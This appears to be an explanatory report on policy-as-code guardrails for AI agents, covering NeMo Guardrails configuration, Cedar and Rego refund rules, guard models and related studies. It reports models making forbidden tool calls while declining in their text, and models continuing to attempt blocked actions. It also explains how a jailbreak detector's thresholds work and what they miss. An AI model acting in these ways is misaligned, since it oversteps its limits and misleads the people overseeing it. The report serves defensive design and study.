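# Policy-as-code guardrails for enterprise AI systems: how they are written, run, tested and audited

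## What is a policy-as-code guardrail?

A policy-as-code guardrail checks an AI system against rules written in a machine-readable file. Programmers version, review and test the file like any other code, and software outside the AI model applies the rules each time the system receives a message, sends a reply or tries to take an action. Companies use these guardrails to hold chatbots and AI agents to business rules, such as which topics a chatbot may discuss or how much money an agent may pay out.

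The industry uses "guardrail" loosely. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer by Krantz and Jonker (2025), applies the word to safeguards at every layer, from cleaning training data to network security. This report uses a narrower sense, in which a guardrail is software outside the main model that checks an input, output or action against a rule and can then allow it, change it, block it or escalate it to a person. The term "policy-as-code" comes from cloud infrastructure management. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the design statement of a widely used open-source tool, defines a policy as a set of rules that governs the behaviour of a software service. It argues for moving those rules out of the service's code so that the people responsible for them can read, change and version them separately.

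An online retailer's customer-service agent might work under three rules. It may discuss only orders and returns, it must never reveal a card number, and it needs a supervisor's approval for any refund of $500 or more.

### One refund request, from message to reply

The agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the orchestrator. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay anyone on its own. The orchestrator passes text to the model, runs the functions the model calls and feeds the results back. Suppose a customer writes that a $620 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back.

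The orchestrator assembles the model's input from the customer's message, a list of available functions and the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model. A check can run as early as this stage and reject a message unrelated to orders or returns.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a function, here to look up the order. Before the lookup runs, a check can confirm that the order belongs to this customer. The database then returns the order record, and a second check can remove the card number before the record enters the model's input. A tool exchange crosses the boundary between the agent and company systems twice, on the way out and on the way back, so checking only the outgoing call would let the card number reach the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) builds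 its design around this return step.

Next the model produces a second tool call, such as `issue_refund(order="48213", amount=620)`. Software holds this call at a place called an enforcement point until a decision arrives. The enforcement point sends the function's name, its arguments and the customer's identity to a policy engine, which evaluates a structured request against a set of policies and returns a decision. The engine finds that 620 exceeds 500 and that no approval is on file, so it returns an instruction to wait for a supervisor. The enforcement point carries out this decision, since the engine does not block calls itself. Many companies place the enforcement point in a gateway, a server through which all traffic between agents and their tools passes.

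Once a supervisor approves, the payment system pays, the orchestrator passes the result to the model, and the model writes a reply. A final check can search the reply for card numbers and off-topic content before the customer sees it.

Checking the topic rule takes more than comparing two numbers. Someone or something has to decide, for example, whether a question about the warranty on a returned kettle counts as "orders and returns". A guard model usually makes that decision. This is a machine-learning model that classifies whether text or an agent's actions break a policy, and it can be wrong.

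### Why a rule in the system prompt is only a request

The retailer could instead write the $500 rule into the system prompt. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that book flights and modify orders, describes this arrangement, in which a multi-page company rulebook "lives only in the system prompt", and finds it insufficient.

An instruction in the system prompt is a weak control because the model receives it in the same form as the customer's message and the order record, as tokens, the word fragments it processes. Training makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions than a stranger's, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model may be swayed by a customer who claims that a manager has already approved the refund, or by instructions hidden in a delivery note. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose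 Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, therefore advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor. It places the control at the orchestrator that runs the model's tool calls, because the model can affect the outside world only through it. A prompt instruction can make the model less likely to propose an unapproved refund, but a check on the tool call can stop the refund even if the model proposes it.

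Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how much the wording of a system prompt affects whether models make forbidden tool calls. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and collected 17,420 usable runs, most of them involving attempts to elicit forbidden actions. Between conditions they changed only the end of the system prompt, adding a safety reminder, an encouragement to use tools freely, or nothing. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across these wordings by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 points for the most sensitive. Even with the safety reminder, there were 219 runs in which the model made the forbidden call and then declined the request in its text, so a reviewer who read only the text would have counted those runs as safe.

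In the same experiment, blocking forbidden calls and returning a denial did not detectably discourage the models from attempting them, contrary to a common hope about enforcement. They kept trying at about the same rate as before. These were adversarial tests on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's request would go wrong today. But even a model that attempts forbidden calls less often needs an outside check to stop the ones it does attempt.

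Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested the effect of the outside check by running prompted agents on four models against imitations of two workplace ticketing systems, with and without a policy boundary around the tools. They counted a failure when protected data entered the model's input, when an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In their main comparison, within a benchmark of 3,621 trials, the boundary reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also dropped, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but completion that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 points in the paired analysis. In four cases, the final answer reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the model's input. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that a boundary around tools cannot control what the agent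 writes in its final answer, so the retailer still needs a check on the reply.

The test closest to the retailer's case comes from a vendor, Skilder. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) call policies that exist only in prompts "probabilistic advice". They tested six models on simulated support tasks behind a layer that rejects refunds above $500, and no forbidden call got through. The design comes close to guaranteeing that result, because the layer checks every refund against the limit. Some models failed tasks in this setup, mostly because they never completed the steps required for access to the tools.

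A second advantage of an outside check is that it can use facts the model doesn't have. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper and that the user has approved, yet break company policy because of a fact missing from the model's context. For example, a refund may need a supervisor's approval, and the staff directory records whether the person who approved it is a supervisor. A model that sees only the chat cannot apply that rule, however well it follows instructions, but a policy engine can receive the directory entry as part of its data.

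The source of each fact therefore matters as much as the rule. If the model filled in a `supervisor_approved` field when calling the refund function, the engine would correctly apply the rule to a value the model might have invented. In AWS's example of a retailer's discount policy, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The engine can safely take the refund amount from the model only because the payment system will pay the same amount that the engine checked.

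### From cloud permissions to AI agents

Policy engines existed for years before anyone connected them to a language model. Open Policy Agent (OPA) was first released in July 2016, according to its *OPA sandbox proposal*. At the time, developers often wrote permission checks directly into each service. With OPA, a service sends a query to a shared engine instead. The engine evaluates the query against policies written in a language called Rego and returns a decision. The OPA project describes Rego as free of side effects and always giving the same output for the same input.

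The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts much of the open-source software behind cloud services, accepted OPA as an early-stage project in March 2018 (CNCF, 2018) and promoted it to its most mature tier in February 2021 (CNCF, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation*, 2021). The 2021 announcement cites a survey of more than 150 organisations in which the two leading uses of OPA were checking configurations (for instance in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines) and authorising requests between programs.

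Two tools released in the spring of 2023 came from largely unrelated traditions. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) reported the release of NeMo Guardrails on April 25. Nvidia's announcement, Cohen's *Right on Track*, gave the example of a customer-service assistant that should not answer questions about the weather, which is close to the retailer's topic rule. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) followed on May 10. Cedar is a language for writing permissions, and AWS used mathematical proof to establish safety properties of a formal model of Cedar's engine. The announcement covered permissions in ordinary applications and did not mention AI.

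More chatbot guardrails then appeared. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished "embedded" rails, which developers train into a model, from "programmable" rails, which a company writes itself and runs in a layer between the user and the model. The startup Guardrails AI started instead with the format and content of the model's output. By September 2023, it let developers define a check either in a specification file or in Python code (Guardrails AI, 2023).

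In December 2023, researchers at Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model that other companies could download and adapt (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). They started from a language model with seven billion parameters and assembled 13,997 labelled prompts and responses to train and test it. Llama Guard takes a conversation and a numbered list of forbidden categories, each with a plain description, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any violated categories. A company can change the policy by changing the list, without retraining the model, but it would have to test how well the model applies the new list.

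The older permission languages are now also used to control agents that issue refunds and edit records. On December 2, 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced a preview of a service that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks them against Cedar rules. The service left preview on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a company attaches policies to its gateway, the service refuses every action that no rule permits, an approach called default deny. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presented an open-source engine that accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files.

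The newest systems do more than check single permissions. *Tether* (2026), from November, sets out policies for one file-upload task in three notations. The Cedar version lists the one file the agent may upload. The Dogwood version forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from a sensitive one and has not rewritten since, so the decision depends on what happened earlier.

### Judgements about text and rules about actions

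Because of this history, "guardrail" refers to two kinds of check. One judges text, usually with a guard model. The other checks actions against deterministic rules, which always give the same decision for the same input.

Policy-as-code guardrails and guard models fail in different ways. A guard model's verdict is an estimate, and the company that deploys it often has to choose the threshold at which it flags text. Krantz and Jonker note that lowering a content filter's threshold catches more problems but also flags more harmless text. Even if developers set up a guard model to give the same output for the same input, its verdict can change when a customer rewords the question.

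The refund rule has no such looseness, but as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness." If the retailer's programmer types "more than 500" where the policy has "500 or more", every refund of exactly $500 goes out without approval until somebody notices. A reviewer can find that mistake by reading one line or running one test, whereas a guard model has no comparable line to read.

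Some rules fall on both sides of this distinction. The retailer's card-number rule concerns text, but software can enforce much of it without machine learning by searching for digit patterns. This search will miss a number that the agent spells out in words, and Millstone and colleagues claim only best effort for pattern masking in free text. Deleting the card field from the order record is more dependable because the software then does not have to recognise the number.

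A rule can also govern an action but depend on what was said in the conversation. For example, a company might require the agent to offer an exchange before it issues a refund, and a person or a program then has to judge whether the agent really made the offer. *PolicyGuard* uses a second language model to make that judgment. *NOMOS* (2026) classifies recent systems by whether a language model or a deterministic gate enforces the written policy.

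A policy file can configure either family, so a guardrail written as code is not necessarily deterministic. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library Configuration Overview* describes a folder that can hold settings, conversation rules, Python functions and the wording of prompts, and a company can version every file in it. But in the design that Rebedea and colleagues describe, when a rule in that folder calls for moderation of a message, the check is another prompt to a language model.

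Vendors now combine the families. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, June 2026) announces that the policies that authorise an agent's actions can also use the results of filters for prompt injection and sensitive data. Microsoft advertises deterministic enforcement and, in the same post, lists a "semantic intent classifier" as part of the policy engine. The engine may apply a rule such as "deny if the classifier reports an injection" the same way every time, but the classifier can still be wrong.

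## How are rules about what an AI system may say written as configuration?

Two of the retailer's rules, on permitted topics and on card numbers, concern text. A company that uses Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails writes such rules in a folder of configuration files. Whoever writes the files has to settle questions that the English rules leave open, such as whether the last four digits count as a card number. They often do this with an unexplained number or a product's built-in definition, and a reader of the company's policy would struggle to trace either back to the rule.

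### Inside a NeMo Guardrails folder

Only `config.yml` is required. According to NVIDIA, this file names the language models in use, gives the main model general instructions, and lists the active checks, which NeMo calls rails, with their settings. Files ending in `.co` contain scripted conversations written in a small language called Colang. `prompts.yml` contains the prompts that some checks send to a language model, and `actions.py` contains Python functions for checks that need ordinary program logic.

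NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts rails into five categories by the event that triggers them:

- Input rails run when a user's message arrives.
- Retrieval rails run on passages that the software has looked up in a document store, before they join the model's input.
- Dialog rails run once NeMo has reduced the user's message to a short standard label, and they steer what the agent does next.
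- Execution rails run before and after an action, such as a tool call.
- Output rails run when the model has produced a reply.

For the retailer's card numbers, an execution rail could clean the result of the order lookup, and an output rail could check the reply.

### The retailer's two rules in NeMo

A small configuration for the two text rules needs two files. The first is `config.yml`:

```yaml
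models:
  - type: main
    engine: openai
    model: retailer-chat-model

rails:
  config:
    sensitive_data_detection:
      output:
        score_threshold: 0.4
        entities:
          - CREDIT_CARD
  input:
    flows:
      - self check input
  output:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on output
```

The second is `prompts.yml`:

```yaml
prompts:
  - task: self_check_input
    content: |
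      Company policy: the customer's message must concern
      an order placed with this store, or a return.

      Customer's message: "{{ user_input }}"

      Should this message be blocked (Yes or No)?
```

The `models` block names the chat model that answers customers (`type: main`) and the kind of interface NeMo uses to call it (`engine`). The `rails` block covers the checks. Its `config` block sets a sensitive-data detector to look for card numbers (`CREDIT_CARD`) in the model's output and act on matches that score above 0.4. These settings have no effect until a check uses them. The two `flows` lists switch the checks on. `self check input` asks a language model to judge the customer's message, and `mask sensitive data on output` hides any card number the detector finds in the reply.

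In `prompts.yml`, the `task` line links the prompt to the check, and the vertical bar after `content` starts a block of ordinary text. NeMo replaces `{{ user_input }}` with the customer's message at each request. The last line sets the form of the answer, and an answer of "Yes" blocks the message. The model that checks messages can be separate from the one that generates replies to customers, but this file names only one model, so it does both jobs.

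The retailer wanted to limit what the agent discusses, but the topic rule checks what the customer asks. The agent could still go off topic while answering a permitted question, and the retailer would need a `self check output` rail, with its own prompt, to catch that. The judge also receives only the latest message. If the agent asks whether the customer means the kettle or the toaster and the customer replies "the second one", the judge could block the reply because it doesn't mention an order.

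### Lists of patterns and data types

A list is the easiest form of rule to read. Anyone can see that the file includes `CREDIT_CARD` but not `PASSPORT`. But each name is only a label for a definition kept elsewhere. For this detector, NeMo relies on Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that NVIDIA says finds credit card numbers, names, locations and other private data in text. Presidio's rules determine whether a gift card number or the last four digits of a bank card would trigger the detector, and the retailer's lawyers have probably never read those rules.

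A company can write its own pattern instead. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide from the enterprise software company Red Hat, uses regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. One pattern, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, matches three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, the format of a US Social Security number. It would miss the same number typed without hyphens. A retailer's pattern for sixteen digits would miss American Express card numbers, which have fifteen, and might hide a sixteen-digit parcel number that the customer needs.

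Lists also don't account for contexts in which a match is harmless. In Red Hat's worked example, an input rail that looks for personal names blocks the message "My name is John Smith". The example also blocks a message containing an email address and any message with the word "password". These settings might suit an internal tool that should never receive personal data, but they would block a shop's customers who give their names and email addresses so that the agent can find their orders.

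### Thresholds on a score

Some checks compute a number for each message and compare it with a threshold in the file. NVIDIA's sample configuration contains the line `length_per_perplexity_threshold: 89.79`, which is part of a check for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). A written policy might require the agent to resist manipulation, but a reader couldn't tell from the number 89.79 how strictly the software applies that requirement.

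The explanation is in a separate reference page, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text: the more surprising the words, the higher the value. The check computes perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and then calculates

```
score = length of the message / perplexity of the message
```

Nvidia's jailbreak check treats any message with a score above 89.79 as a jailbreak attempt. That threshold is the mean score of a collection of known jailbreaks. On the developers' data, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other messages. The mean is an odd choice of threshold because a few very high scores pull it up. The median jailbreak scored 47.32, so more than half of the jailbreaks go undetected.

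Because perplexity is in the denominator, the formula flags text that is long and predictable. A customer's fluent complaint with a perplexity of 20 would cross the threshold once its length exceeded about 1,800. NVIDIA does not give the unit of length, but if it is characters, a complaint of some 300 words could be flagged as an attack. The customer might not learn why. In NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the blocked user sees only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", while the name of the rail that blocked the message appears in the log.

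A second threshold in the same block, 1845.65, applies to the perplexity of a message's beginning and end. It catches the strings of near-gibberish that some automated attacks attach to a request. This check found 49 of 50 such attacks in Nvidia's data, with false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary messages. Both checks are meant for English, and Nvidia warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on program code. A shop could therefore wrongly flag more messages from its Spanish-speaking customers, even though nobody wrote a rule about language.

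When a configuration file leaves out a threshold, a default applies. For the personal-data detector, NVIDIA's guide gives a default of 0.2 and an example of 0.6, whereas the code reference shows 0.4 as the default of an internal function. The two defaults may be compatible, since the configuration can override the function. But a compliance officer who found no `score_threshold` in the file would need a programmer to find out which number applies.

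### Prompts for a judging model

A prompt can state a rule in nearly the same words as the company's policy, which makes prompts attractive for rules about topics and tone. Red Hat's sample prompt lists a bulleted "company policy" for user messages, which the judge uses to decide whether to block them. For example, messages should not try to make the bot respond "in an inappropriate manner" and should not share personal information. Replies should be "helpful, polite, and non-controversial".

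Anyone can read these rules, but two readers may apply them differently, and the file does not show how the judging model will apply them. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guard models on custom policies, includes a checklist for the rules its developers generated. The checklist excludes subjective words such as "inappropriate", "excessive" and "reasonable", and requires criteria on which two human annotators would agree. Red Hat's sample would fail this checklist because of its first adjective. The retailer's rule, "must concern an order placed with this store, or a return", comes closer to meeting it, though two annotators might still disagree about a customer who asks whether a kettle is safe to use while waiting to return it.

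A prompt also doesn't specify which model will apply it. If the retailer changes the model in `config.yml`, the same prompt can produce different verdicts, so the retailer has to version and test the prompt and the model together.

### Scripted conversations and Python checks

With Colang, a company writes out pieces of the conversation in advance. The retailer might deflect off-topic questions like this:

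```
define user ask off topic
  "What's the weather tomorrow?"
  "Can you help me write a CV?"

define bot explain scope
  "I can only help with orders and returns."

define flow off topic
  user ask off topic
  bot explain scope
```

The first block defines a kind of user message by a label, `ask off topic`, and two examples. The second block defines a reply word for word. The flow makes the agent give that reply when a user message has that label.

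NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains how NeMo matches a message to a flow. NeMo finds the five examples closest to the message and puts them into a prompt, which a language model uses to choose a label. If a flow begins with that label, NeMo follows the flow's fixed script, so the model's judgement determines which script runs. If no flow matches, NeMo has the language model decide what to do next and write a reply if no ready-made one exists.

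What happens to messages that match no flow matters more for the retailer. In Nvidia's tutorial, the only flow concerns greetings. When the user asks for the capital of France, the model labels the message `ask general question`, no flow matches that label, and the model answers "Paris". The flows therefore catch only listed topics and those the model treats as similar enough, and everything else goes through. The retailer's rule, however, permits only two topics. To enforce it, the retailer would need the topic check from `prompts.yml` or a model made for the purpose, such as Nvidia's topic-control model.

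Colang 1.0 remains the default while version 2.0 is in beta. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists "absence of a formal language description" among the limitations of 1.0, so what a policy file means ultimately depends on how the software runs it. Version 2.0 drops keywords such as `define`, according to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, so companies will have to convert their existing rules. It also can't yet log which rails a message activated, so a company that faces audits may have reason to wait.

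When a rule needs arithmetic, a flow can call a Python function. In Red Hat's example, which limits message length, the function counts words and returns "blocked" when the count is greater than 100. A separate Colang file holds the message for the user, "Please keep your message under 100 words". A message of exactly 100 words therefore passes the check but breaks the stated rule. The mismatch is trivial, but it arises because the limit is written in two files, once in code and once in English. The retailer's $500 limit could become inconsistent in the same way.

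### The same choices in other products

The startup Guardrails AI calls each check in its library a validator. A validator tests a piece of text or data and reports whether it passes. The developer who attaches the validator also chooses what happens when the test fails, such as an error, an automatic correction or a new request to the model, so the test and its consequence are next to each other in the code. NeMo puts the consequence in the name of the flow, so `detect sensitive data on output` blocks a reply and `mask sensitive data on output` edits it.

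Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a managed service, leaves the company with less to write. According to AWS's *GuardrailPiiEntityConfig*, the reference for its personal-data settings, the company picks from a fixed list of types, including `CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD`, `ADDRESS` and `AGE`, and can add regular expressions for items such as booking numbers. Amazon maintains the detectors for the listed types, so the company doesn't have to write those patterns, but it can't read or change how the types are defined. Managed settings can still be kept in a versioned file. For a related product, AWS documents how to declare a guardrail's list of personal-data types in a CloudFormation template, a text file from which AWS sets up cloud services.

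An example in OpenAI's guardrails library defines a jailbreak check in a few lines of JSON, a common data format, with the name of a judging model and a `confidence_threshold` of 0.7. That threshold can't be read as a 70% chance of an attack unless somebody has compared the model's scores with actual outcomes, even though 0.7 looks more familiar than 89.79.

### Guard models that take the policy as input

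The retailer's topic check gives a general chat model a custom prompt. Developers have also trained guard models to apply whatever policy a company supplies. Older guard models, such as Llama Guard, learned a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech. Llama Guard accepts new categories in its prompt, but *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that it adapts poorly outside subjects related to toxicity, and that a later version did badly on the paper's own test of business rules. The paper cites Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. Offering a refund is harmless by any general standard, so a model trained to spot harm is unlikely to flag it.

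To train DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation. Their rules include "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". DynaGuard takes a set of rules and a conversation and returns PASS or FAIL. If the company wants, it also gives an explanation, which the chat model can use to correct its reply. DynaGuard can't apply the 60-day rule unless the conversation contains the date of the order.

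OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. They have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes both free to download and modify. The company puts its policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message. The policy's author also decides the form of the answer. It can be a single digit or a record such as this one, adapted from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) to the retailer's card rule:

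```json
{
  "violation": 1,
  "rule_ids": ["C1"],
  "confidence": "high",
  "rationale": "The reply contains a full card number."
}
```

The guide's advice on writing policies resembles advice for human moderators. It recommends separate parts for instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples, and warns against the words "generally" and "usually". It also advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence in a conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best, although the models can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt made the models slightly less accurate. A company with a forty-page conduct manual would thus have to condense it and decide what to leave out. OpenAI also concedes that a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at a single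 task.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give the clearest definition of what such a model should compute. A policy *p* is an ordered list of pairs, each with an identifier ℓ and a rule *r* in plain language:

```
p = [(ℓ1, r1), (ℓ2, r2), ..., (ℓM, rM)]
```

The guard also receives a record *c* of the interaction, including the user's requests, the agent's messages and actions, and the results that tools returned. The correct answer is the set of identifiers whose rules the agent broke:

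```
S*(p, c) = { ℓj in p : c supports a violation of rj, within the assessment scope }
```

The rules normally apply to the agent's conduct, so a customer's malicious request is not in itself a violation. AdaGuard outputs a short analysis, followed by the identifiers of the violated rules in policy order, or "NR" if there are none.

Suppose the retailer's policy contains T1, "Discuss only orders and returns", and C1, "Never reveal any part of a card number". The agent confirms a refund "to your card ending in 4417". The correct set is {C1}. If the retailer changes C1 to allow the last four digits, the same conversation should produce NR. Identifiers have meaning only within their policy, so another company could use C1 for a different rule. To teach the model to follow the policy it is given, Feng and colleagues trained it on pairs of examples in which they either changed a permission, limit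 or exception and kept the conversation fixed, or kept the policy and changed what the agent did. Wording also matters, because a rule against attempting an action and a rule against completing it give different answers when the tool call fails.

A guard model may nevertheless give the right verdict without relying on the relevant rule. *LPG* (2026), which introduces a competing guard model, tested this by deleting from each policy only the rules that a conversation had broken, which should change the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard's larger version changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model that Hoover and colleagues had not trained, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. One explanation is that specialised training teaches a model what violations usually look like, and it then flags them even when no rule forbids them.

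*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested LPG's own guard on 200 cases that broke a rule, mixing irrelevant rules into each policy. The guard cited the broken rule's correct position in the list 91–95% of the time, even after the researchers shuffled the rules or added more irrelevant ones. The guard can therefore match a case to a rule, but a correct citation does not prove that its verdict depended on that rule. Written explanations need similar caution. Feng and colleagues, for example, rewarded AdaGuard for correct verdicts but did not separately check the facts in its analysis.

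When a company makes a small change to a policy, a guard model can ignore it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a policy that originally let an agent keep certain data for up to 90 days and was then edited to allow only 30. Under the edited policy, the guard still classified a request for 90 days as compliant. This is a single example, but a deterministic rule would have caught the violation. Limits on days or dollars belong in deterministic rules, even when a guard model could read them in the policy text.

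### When the policy goes into the main model's prompt

Some configuration involves no separate check. NeMo adds the general instructions in `config.yml` to the main model's prompt, so a line such as "discuss only orders and returns" is only a request to the model, even though it is in the same versioned file as the rails. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, uses this approach by design. Its "codified policies" are rules that a company versions and tests like code, then inserts into the model's input for the model to apply through its own reasoning.

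Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, measured how well rules work when they are written in a prompt. They took 200 real incidents from a financial company's security team and asked two models, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-5.2, to draft a response plan for each, choosing from five possible actions. One version of the prompt had an empty section for operational rules, while the other gave each rule one line in that section, with the action concerned and the reason. A deterministic program then checked the resulting 800 plans against the same rules.

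| Author of the plan | Broke a rule, no policy text | Broke a rule, with policy text |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 36% | 87% |
| gpt-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model much worse and the other slightly better. Every violation involved an action that needed approval, and 431 of the 466 were proposals to restore a computer to service. Barbieri and colleagues do not establish why the text made the first model worse. Mentioning restoration, for instance in a rule that evidence must be collected first, may have made the model more likely to propose it. The checking program removed all 466 unapproved actions, and no plan lost a step that the human analysts had also taken.

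The percentages depend on how the study defined a violation. The models could not obtain approval, so every restricted action they proposed counted as a violation, even though an analyst would have reviewed the plan before anyone carried it out. The study found no violations in the analysts' plans, but it had no approval logs and assumed approval where analysts had isolated a computer from the network. Only two of the four rules were ever relevant, and both models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. These limitations are less likely to explain the difference between the two prompts, because the incidents, actions and checker stayed the same. A retailer that moves its chatbot to another provider could see compliance change sharply even if the wording of its policy stayed the same.

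## How are rules about what an AI agent may do written as code?

The $500 refund limit applies to a number in a tool call, so the retailer can write it in a permission language and let a policy engine decide whether to allow each refund. Cedar and Rego can both express the limit, but they differ in which mistakes an author can make without noticing and in how much anyone can prove about the finished rules.

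### From tool call to permission request

Cedar determines whether a principal may perform an action on a resource in a given context. The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds any other facts about it. Tool calls do not arrive as Cedar requests. AWS's *Policy Overview* explains that the gateway in Amazon's AgentCore service builds the request from the tool call and the caller's login token.

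Suppose the agent requests a $120 refund for a signed-in customer. In simplified form, the gateway would send the engine this:

```
principal: OAuthUser "customer-8841"
           tags: { "account_status": "clear" }
action:    "RefundTarget___process_refund"
resource:  Gateway "retail-gateway"
context:   { "input": { "orderId": "48213", "amount": 120 } }
```

The principal and its tags come from the token, and the action and everything under `input` come from the model's tool call. The resource is the gateway, not the order or the money, so a rule about particular orders has to use the context.

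### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar policy has three parts, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, set out. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope limits which principals, actions and resources the policy covers. Optional conditions follow, introduced by `when` or `unless`. Here is the retailer's limit, with a second rule that stops refunds to accounts under fraud review:

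```cedar
// Refunds under $500 may go ahead.
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

// No refunds to accounts under review.
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
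)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account_status") &&
  principal.getTag("account_status") == "under_review"
};
```

The engine tests each policy against the request and collects the ones whose scope and conditions all hold. If *S* is that collection, the decision is:

```
Allow   if S contains at least one permit and no forbid
Deny    otherwise
```

The formula produces default deny, because an empty *S* means a refusal. It also means that a single matching `forbid` defeats any number of permits. The order of the policies makes no difference. Three requests show how this works:

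| Request | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120, account clear | Yes, 120 < 500 | No | Allow |
| $500, account clear | No, 500 is not less than 500 | No | Deny |
| $120, account under review | Yes | Yes | Deny |

No policy mentions refunds of $500 or more. The engine refuses the second request only because nothing permits it.

The retailer wanted a supervisor to look at the refund in that case instead of a flat refusal, but Cedar can only return Allow or Deny. Cutler and colleagues note that the engine also reports which policies determined the decision. It would therefore list the fraud rule for the third refusal and no policy for the second, and the surrounding software could use that difference to decide when to ask a supervisor. It may be cleaner to add another `permit` for callers whose token carries a supervisor's role, so that the supervisor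 submits the larger refund personally.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but implements it as `amount < 500`, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500. For this retailer, `<` is correct. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so if the refund tool accepts amounts with cents, such as $499.99, the author has to use Cedar's decimal type and write `context.input.amount.lessThan(decimal("500.0"))`.

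### When a fact is missing

The call to `hasTag` in the fraud rule checks that the token contains an account status before the next line reads it. Without that check, a token with no status would cause an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Cedar's security documentation calls this "skip-on-error", and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same behaviour. Ignoring a broken `permit` is safe because it can't cause a request to be allowed, but ignoring a broken `forbid` could allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

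The existence check prevents the error but not the bad outcome. If the login system stopped sending account statuses, the fraud rule's condition would simply be false, and customers under review would get their refunds. The retailer can guard against this by turning the condition round:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
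  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
unless {
  principal.hasTag("account_status") &&
  principal.getTag("account_status") == "clear"
};
```

A missing status now blocks the refund, so a fault in the login system would stop every refund. That would be annoying but hard to overlook.

### The same rule in Rego

In Rego, the retailer might write:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

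allow if {
    input.action == "process_refund"
    input.amount < 500
    not under_review
}

needs_supervisor if {
    input.action == "process_refund"
    input.amount >= 500
    not under_review
}

under_review if input.caller.account_status == "under_review"
```

`input` is the structured data that the calling service sends, and a rule applies only if every line inside its braces is true. The file produces the same results for the three requests, except that the $500 refund also makes `needs_supervisor` true. Rego can return any structured value, so the retailer can express the escalation in the policy itself.

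Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying, as Cutler and colleagues point out, so the word `allow` has no special meaning and policy authors must define it themselves. The retailer therefore has to write default deny as a line of code. If somebody deletes that line, a request that no rule allows produces no value instead of `false`, and the service that queried the policy needs its own rule for handling the missing result.

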